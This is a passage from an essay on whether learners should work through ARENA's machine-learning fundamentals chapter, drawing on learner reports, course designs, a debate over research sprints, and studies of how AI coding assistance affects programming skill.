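Most of these judgements rest on whether a later part of ARENA depends on the day in question. That test is sensible for someone with limited time who wants to get to transformers, but it is narrower than asking what a researcher ought to understand. Oddly, it also counts against building batch normalisation, which PyTorch supplies ready-made, as it does Adam, and which GPT-2 doesn't use. But building it gives practice in writing modules, which carries over to later work. An optimizer exercise offers less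 of that practice, although it may help more when a training run goes wrong.

The guide also proposes day 0.2 as part of a cheap test of whether someone can study ARENA alone:

1. Do enough of day 0.0 to be able to move on.
2. Do day 0.2. Anyone who can finish it can probably work through the rest of the material.
3. To be surer, do day 1.1, on building a transformer.
4. Note how long each day took and decide whether a larger part of the course is worth the time.

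Day 0.2 suits this purpose because its tests give a learner a clear answer without a teacher. But a few days' work can't show whether someone will keep going for months. One ARENA 5.0 participant recalled losing momentum after a first week of studying the material at home. The guide's writer hadn't studied the course alone and already knew much of the theory, so the guide's estimates of what is easy may be optimistic for a beginner.

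One person who replied to the guide had skipped the whole chapter because they had covered similar content at university and in other courses. They were studying part-time and had reached the transformer week. They didn't mention any trouble from skipping, but they replied too early to say much about the later weeks. Another person recommended leaving the logging and plotting code to a language model and saving one's own effort for the main exercises, which fits the guide's advice to use the solutions for logging and plotting.

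A software engineer with a background in iPhone apps had the opposite experience. They first attended ARBOx, a short bootcamp in Oxford built on ARENA's materials, where they were often the weaker partner in pair programming and struggled to remember basic PyTorch syntax. The biggest obstacles were gaps in their knowledge of PyTorch, linear algebra and tensor operations. The engineer had trained image classifiers at work for about a year using TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, but that hadn't been enough preparation.

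After Oxford, the engineer spent about four weeks on ARENA's fundamentals, deliberately going slowly to understand the exercises as well as finish them. The engineer made flashcards, watched videos and did the extra reading that people at a bootcamp tend to skim. The engineer thought the basics would be useful in any machine-learning job. The account is persuasive about why somebody might need the chapter, but it doesn't show how well the slower method worked, because the engineer was still working through the fundamentals when writing it.

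The latest report, from the end of November 2026, is *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang completed the course alone and gave it 9 out of 10 for usefulness and enjoyment, but found the order of the sections sometimes confusing and said that studying alone could be isolating. Zhang is a software engineer who had encountered machine learning during a master's degree in computer science, before GPT-2 came out in 2019. Earlier in 2026, Zhang had started learning interpretability with an AI tutor. Zhang often referred to the 2025 guide and offered the report as an addendum to it.

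The 9 is one rating of the whole course from someone who finished it, so, like ARENA's enjoyment scores, it can't be treated as a rating of the first chapter. People who give up on day 0.1 rarely write about it, though their reports would be the most useful for judging whether the opening chapter puts beginners off.

### Shorter and part-time courses

Courses that reuse ARENA's materials have less time for them, and the fundamentals are an obvious place to save some. ARBOx gave the engineer's group one week of prerequisites, followed by two weeks in Oxford. ARENA also has people prepare at home, but ARBOx has them do more of the groundwork before they meet. This disadvantages those who most need the groundwork, because they do it without a partner or a teaching assistant and then discover their gaps while paired with a stronger programmer. The engineer still found the paired sessions valuable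 and said the more experienced partners were patient.

AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals* is a free course that meets on 14 Saturdays between 21 November 2026 and 6 March 2027, from nine to five, with up to 12 people and an instructor. Each learner follows a plan of the ARENA sections most relevant to their goals, so the course has no fixed fundamentals week. Learners need to know Python and either have a solid grounding in mathematics or be taking courses to get one. Familiarity with PyTorch helps, but they can learn it during the course.

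At one notebook per Saturday, the fundamentals chapter alone would take six of the 14 sessions, so some choice like this is unavoidable. Someone who followed the 2025 guide and did only days 0.0 and 0.2 could be building a transformer by the third or fourth Saturday.

These learners and organisers disagree about how much of the chapter to do, but most of their advice is compatible. Those who skipped all of it had learned the material elsewhere, and the engineer who hadn't went back to learn it. Ray tracing is the part people most readily drop. The learner who kept the 2023 log found it too advanced to be necessary, and the 2025 guide rejects it for much the same reason. The skills they value most are handling tensors and assembling modules, which learners use again almost immediately in the transformer exercises. AI Safety Montréal differs slightly in that it lets people learn PyTorch as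 they go, but with an instructor in the room.

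## Is rebuilding networks by hand a good use of time? The argument in 2025 and 2026

Learners who disagree about ray tracing or optimizers usually still think ARENA is worth working through. Some people in AI safety doubt this and would rather learners spent much of that time on research. Most of their arguments are about the whole bootcamp and apply only partly to its first week.

### Exercises or research sprints

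*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, online by early February 2026, makes the case in most detail. Its author had been a participant and teaching assistant at ARENA and was a research manager at MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. The proposal is to replace the teaching with four one-week research sprints. An optional opening week would cover practical skills, such as setting up infrastructure, estimating how many GPUs a project needs and coding with language models. The first three sprints would cover interpretability, evaluations, and fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In the fourth, participants would choose a topic or contribute to open-source software.

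The author mainly complains that ARENA's exercises are small and self-contained, with one right answer and ready-made tests, while researchers have to decide what to test and how, without an answer key. The complaint fits the fundamentals chapter well, since Redwood's designers liked small exercises for their fast feedback. The two views are compatible, because quick checks help people learn to write a layer but do little to teach them which experiment to run. The disagreement is about how long to spend learning to write layers before learning to choose experiments.

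The proposal's author defers on this point to Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors at MATS. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (Nanda, 2025), he recommends three stages:

1. Spend at most one month on the basics.
2. Spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each.
3. Move gradually to more ambitious work in sprints of one to two weeks, and continue the ones that go well.

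Nanda's reason is that people notice what they don't know once they are working on a project, and then have a better idea of why it matters. The fundamentals chapter would take up a large share of the month on his schedule. The bootcamp version would use about a quarter of it, and someone learning alone might need around half, going by participants' estimates.

He doesn't include it in his first steps. He assumes basic Python and introductory machine learning, starts with ARENA's day 1.1 on building a transformer, and suggests using language models to fill in gaps such as PyTorch basics. He still thinks learners should write a simple transformer from scratch and know the core interpretability techniques well enough to code them. He makes an exception for sparse autoencoders, which are tools for finding features inside a network: learners need to write code that uses one but don't need to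 train one. By the same logic, someone who wants to study transformers should build one but can import the Adam optimizer instead of writing it.

The delay is longer for part-time learners. A commenter on the 2025 self-study guide calculated that ARENA has four weeks of content, or 20 days. At one day of content a week, learners would put off their own projects by 20 weeks, which the commenter rounded up to half a year. The fundamentals take up at least five of those weeks.

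The proposal's author would keep this content but have applicants learn it beforehand and pass an automated test, for instance 30 questions on four notebooks with a pass mark of 80%. One commenter objected that someone who did a notebook every two weeks would need most of a year to qualify. The author replied that people can get most of a notebook's value without finishing it. As a participant, the author had tried only two of the five large notebooks by the end of the interpretability week, but later taught that week after skimming the others. This is a fair argument against doing every exercise, but a weaker one for a quiz, because the author already knew how to write and train networks, and questions about a module can't easily test whether someone can write one that works.

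JamesH, a member of ARENA's team, agreed with part of the proposal. He expected four weeks of sprints to be more effective than ARENA for people who already knew its materials. But he doubted that enough of them would apply, because people generally struggle to work through the materials alone. He also argued that the field already has many research programmes and relatively few that teach skills, so converting a skills programme into a research one would probably add little.

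The sizes of the programmes support him. MATS has supported more than 630 researchers, and Anthropic has had more than 200 people in its Fellows programme since early 2025. ARENA's five runs from autumn 2024 to June 2026 had 144 participants. These totals cover different periods, and they don't rule out a need for week-long sprints, which JamesH thought the field could use more of but saw as a separate project. James Lester, who has worked on admissions and evaluation for ARBOx, the two-week course in Oxford, also wanted sprints as a next step after ARENA.

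JamesH does not recommend ARENA to everyone. When asked about one experienced person who mostly wanted to improve at interpretability, JamesH said there would probably be better ways to spend the time.

The proposal's author, ARENA's most detailed critic, still sees value in part of the fundamentals chapter. In the comments, they recommended ARBOx over ARENA because it gives much of the value in 40% of the time. ARBOx's second run lasted ten days, with one day on CNNs (the subject of ARENA's day 0.2), one on transformers, three on interpretability, two on reinforcement learning and three on a project. The author thought the biggest omission was an exercise on how research reduces risk, and didn't ask for optimizers or backpropagation to be restored. But they called writing networks in PyTorch and creating training loops a "small (but crucial!)" part of machine learning.

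### Selection, signalling and skill

JamesH and the proposal's author both said it was hard to measure the effect of four weeks of sprints compared with four weeks of ARENA. Nobody can watch the same person take both courses, and comparing different people has other problems.

Suppose a course admits 25 people, 10 of whom would have found work in AI safety within a year anyway. If 13 find work, the course made a difference to three of them, but its organisers can observe only the total. The other 10 are in that total because of selection, since the organisers picked promising applicants. Even the three may have benefited from signalling, meaning that employers took admission as a sign of ability, whatever the course taught.

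ARENA's own figures show how large the selection problem can be. At the end of ARENA 5.0, eight of 28 participants had confirmed offers of full-time work or study in technical AI safety. ARENA noted that most of the eight already had their offers when they arrived, so the bootcamp didn't lead to those offers. But these participants also didn't need the bootcamp as a signal to get an offer, and ARENA reported that they came largely because the content would help them do the work better.

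*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* originally argued that the bootcamp's biggest benefit to the field was signalling. It cited the many participants who had done safety research before they came, and at least four people who had gone on from ARBOx, a course lasting only two weeks, to selective research programmes (two to LASR Labs, one to MATS and one to Anthropic Fellows). When JamesH questioned this, its author conceded that "signalling" might be the wrong word and restated the argument as one about selection: those four probably had a very good chance without ARBOx, and if ARBOx did help them a lot, it isn't clear what ARENA's three extra weeks add. JamesH thought the same four people showed that a structured course makes someone a better applicant. Without a comparison group, the four placements are consistent with either explanation.

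JamesH mentioned a more useful comparison, which ARENA hadn't published, of applicants close to the borderline for admission. It found that attending had an effect. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off should be similar, so selection matters much less. JamesH acknowledged that signalling remains a problem, because only those admitted can put ARENA on their CVs.

Lester called the signalling explanation "at best incomplete". ARBOx participants rated their agreement that the course helped them develop technical skills at 9.15 out of 10 on average, much higher than their agreement with statements about signalling. Lester warned that such ratings can mislead and said a six-month follow-up was under way. Lester also thought much of ARBOx's value came from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which people can't easily get by studying alone.

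One ARENA participant, who had since completed MATS, likewise said that confidence and relationships were among the most valuable things they gained from the bootcamp, and that solving the exercises hadn't made them much better at research. If that is typical, a week of fundamentals might help participants about as much as a week of sprints, because both bring people together in person.

All of this evidence is about whole courses. The fundamentals week would be easier to study, because it is optional and everyone leaves with ARENA on their CV whether or not they attended it. ARENA could ask for volunteers happy with either option, randomly assign them to the fundamentals week or a research sprint, and give both groups the same practical task at the end of the bootcamp. Each run has fewer than 30 people, so ARENA would probably need several runs to detect an effect that wasn't large.

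### Image networks or a transformer

Safety research now deals mostly with language models, so a learner might reasonably ask why they are practicing on photographs and handwritten digits. McDougall's answer is that the first chapter only has to lay groundwork. This explains why the chapter's networks can be old, but not why learners couldn't lay the same groundwork with a transformer.

Learners could get most of the same practice by building GPT-2, since a transformer also has nested modules and skip connections. GPT-2's weights are public, so learners can test their code by loading them, just as they do with ResNet-34. They would mostly miss convolution, pooling and batch normalisation, which GPT-2 doesn't use.

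The better argument for images is that they are easier to start with. Someone who starts with GPT-2 has to learn attention, tensor shapes and PyTorch's modules all at once, so a wrong output could have many causes. A digit classifier has two linear layers, trains quickly and makes mistakes that anyone can see. This applies Shlegeris's case for small exercises to the order of the topics. It matters most for beginners and hardly at all for people who already write PyTorch.

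It also justifies only part of day 0.2. The iPhone engineer who struggled at ARBOx already had experience with image classifiers, but the transformer exercises evidently required something else. On a shorter route, learners would do the preparation on tensors, build and train the digit classifier, and go straight to the transformer. They would meet skip paths a few days later and could come back to convolutions if a project needed them. They would miss the practice of assembling a deep network from simple parts that the ResNet provides, and some might find the transformer too big a jump.

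The remaining days have weaker links to language models, though the 2025 guide suggests that training GANs might be useful practice for actor-critic methods in the reinforcement learning week. GANs train two networks against each other and are often unstable, and actor-critic methods also train two networks together.

### When AI writes the code

AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI labs. Elsewhere, 84% of developers use AI coding tools or plan to, according to a figure cited in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026). A model can write a convolution or Adam in seconds, so being able to write one by hand has little value in itself.

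In its call for the Anthropic Residency, a paid research placement whose applications closed on 22 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that as models improve, AI research depends increasingly on choosing a good agenda and judging which questions deserve the effort. The ARENA participant who had completed MATS made a similar point, arguing that ARENA mainly teaches technical coding skills, which are the skills coding agents are most likely to replace.

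The Residency is for professors, company founders and senior engineers, so Anthropic's remark isn't advice to beginners. Anthropic doesn't require residents to have a background in machine learning, but it gives them time for self-study, talks and guidance to catch up. Anthropic Fellows don't need machine learning experience either, and the main technical requirement is strong Python, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). People can evidently enter some research programmes without having built a ResNet, though they will probably have to learn how networks work once they are there.

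The main reason to learn by hand is now to be able to supervise AI. Anthropic has said that people will still need the skills to catch errors, guide output and oversee AI in high-stakes settings. Learners can make many such errors in the fundamentals chapter. For example, a weight stored in an ordinary tensor never trains, and PyTorch gives no warning. A person who has made that mistake may recognise it in code written by an AI model. This argument holds only if people learn less when a model does the exercise for them.

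Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes to complete two short programming tasks with it. Half of them, chosen at random, also had an AI assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on concepts, reading code and debugging, without AI.

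The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and the gap was largest on the debugging questions. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, although all of its members finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI didn't. The typical person without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical person with AI. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI probably learned more by solving those errors.

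They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| What participants did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and solved errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
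| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the more curious or capable ones may have been more likely to ask about concepts. The low score for debugging with AI is still relevant to ARENA, because it is tempting to send a failed test from its notebooks to a chatbot. People who retyped the AI's code by hand did no better on the quiz than people who pasted it, so copying out ARENA's provided solution to batch normalisation may teach little more than reading it.

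The trial lasted about an hour and the quiz followed immediately. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, also tested people two days later. They gave computer science students three introductory tasks in C, with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search, and analysed results from 55 of them. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the tasks and the web search group 69%, but the ChatGPT group remembered less about them afterwards (41% against 53%). After 48 hours the scores were 39% and 52%. Because the gap hardly changed, the ChatGPT group appears to have learned less in the first place rather than forgotten faster. However, the questions were partly about details of the students' own solutions, and remembering those details doesn't show that a student can write another program.

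The wider evidence is less negative. Maier and colleagues combined ten studies, published from 2023 to 2025, in which 1,069 school and university students learned programming with or without AI. On average, students who learned with AI scored 0.14 standard deviations higher in exams, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.47, so the average effect could be a small harm or a moderate benefit. The results depended heavily on whether students could use AI in the exam, as they could in three of the studies.

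Individual courses differ widely from this average. Maier and colleagues estimated that the studies' true effects have a variance of 0.25, or a standard deviation of 0.5, so most courses would fall between about −0.9 and 1.1. Shen and Tamkin's −0.74 is within that range. This variation isn't surprising, because "AI assistance" covers both a tutor that explains an error and a tool that writes the assignment.

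The two experiments support having ARENA's learners write the important exercises without generated code, but they don't show that the exercises should involve rebuilding parts of PyTorch. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people learned a library by using it, and those without AI learned more. An exercise in which learners use PyTorch's Adam and then find out why a training run has failed might prepare them to check a model's code at least as well as writing Adam would.

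The experiments are also compatible with the advice to leave logging to a model. The person who gave it would highlight the training loop, ask a coding assistant to record the loss and accuracy in Weights and Biases, and look over the result. The learner gets less practice with a logging tool but has more time for the network itself.

ARENA offers help with using GPT models, but the offer doesn't specify which exercises to do unaided. Nanda more specifically suggests that learners explain a technique to a model in their own words, pretend somebody else wrote the explanation so that the model is less likely to flatter them, and revise it until the model finds no more mistakes. The learner still does the explaining, much as the people in the Trio trial who asked only about concepts still wrote their own code.

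Doing without AI takes some discipline. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, as did about 25% in the second, after stricter warnings. These were paid online workers with little reason to care about learning the library, so ARENA's learners may well follow the rule more often. At the bootcamp they also work beside a partner, whereas someone doing day 0.2 at home has only the tests, which AI-written code will pass.
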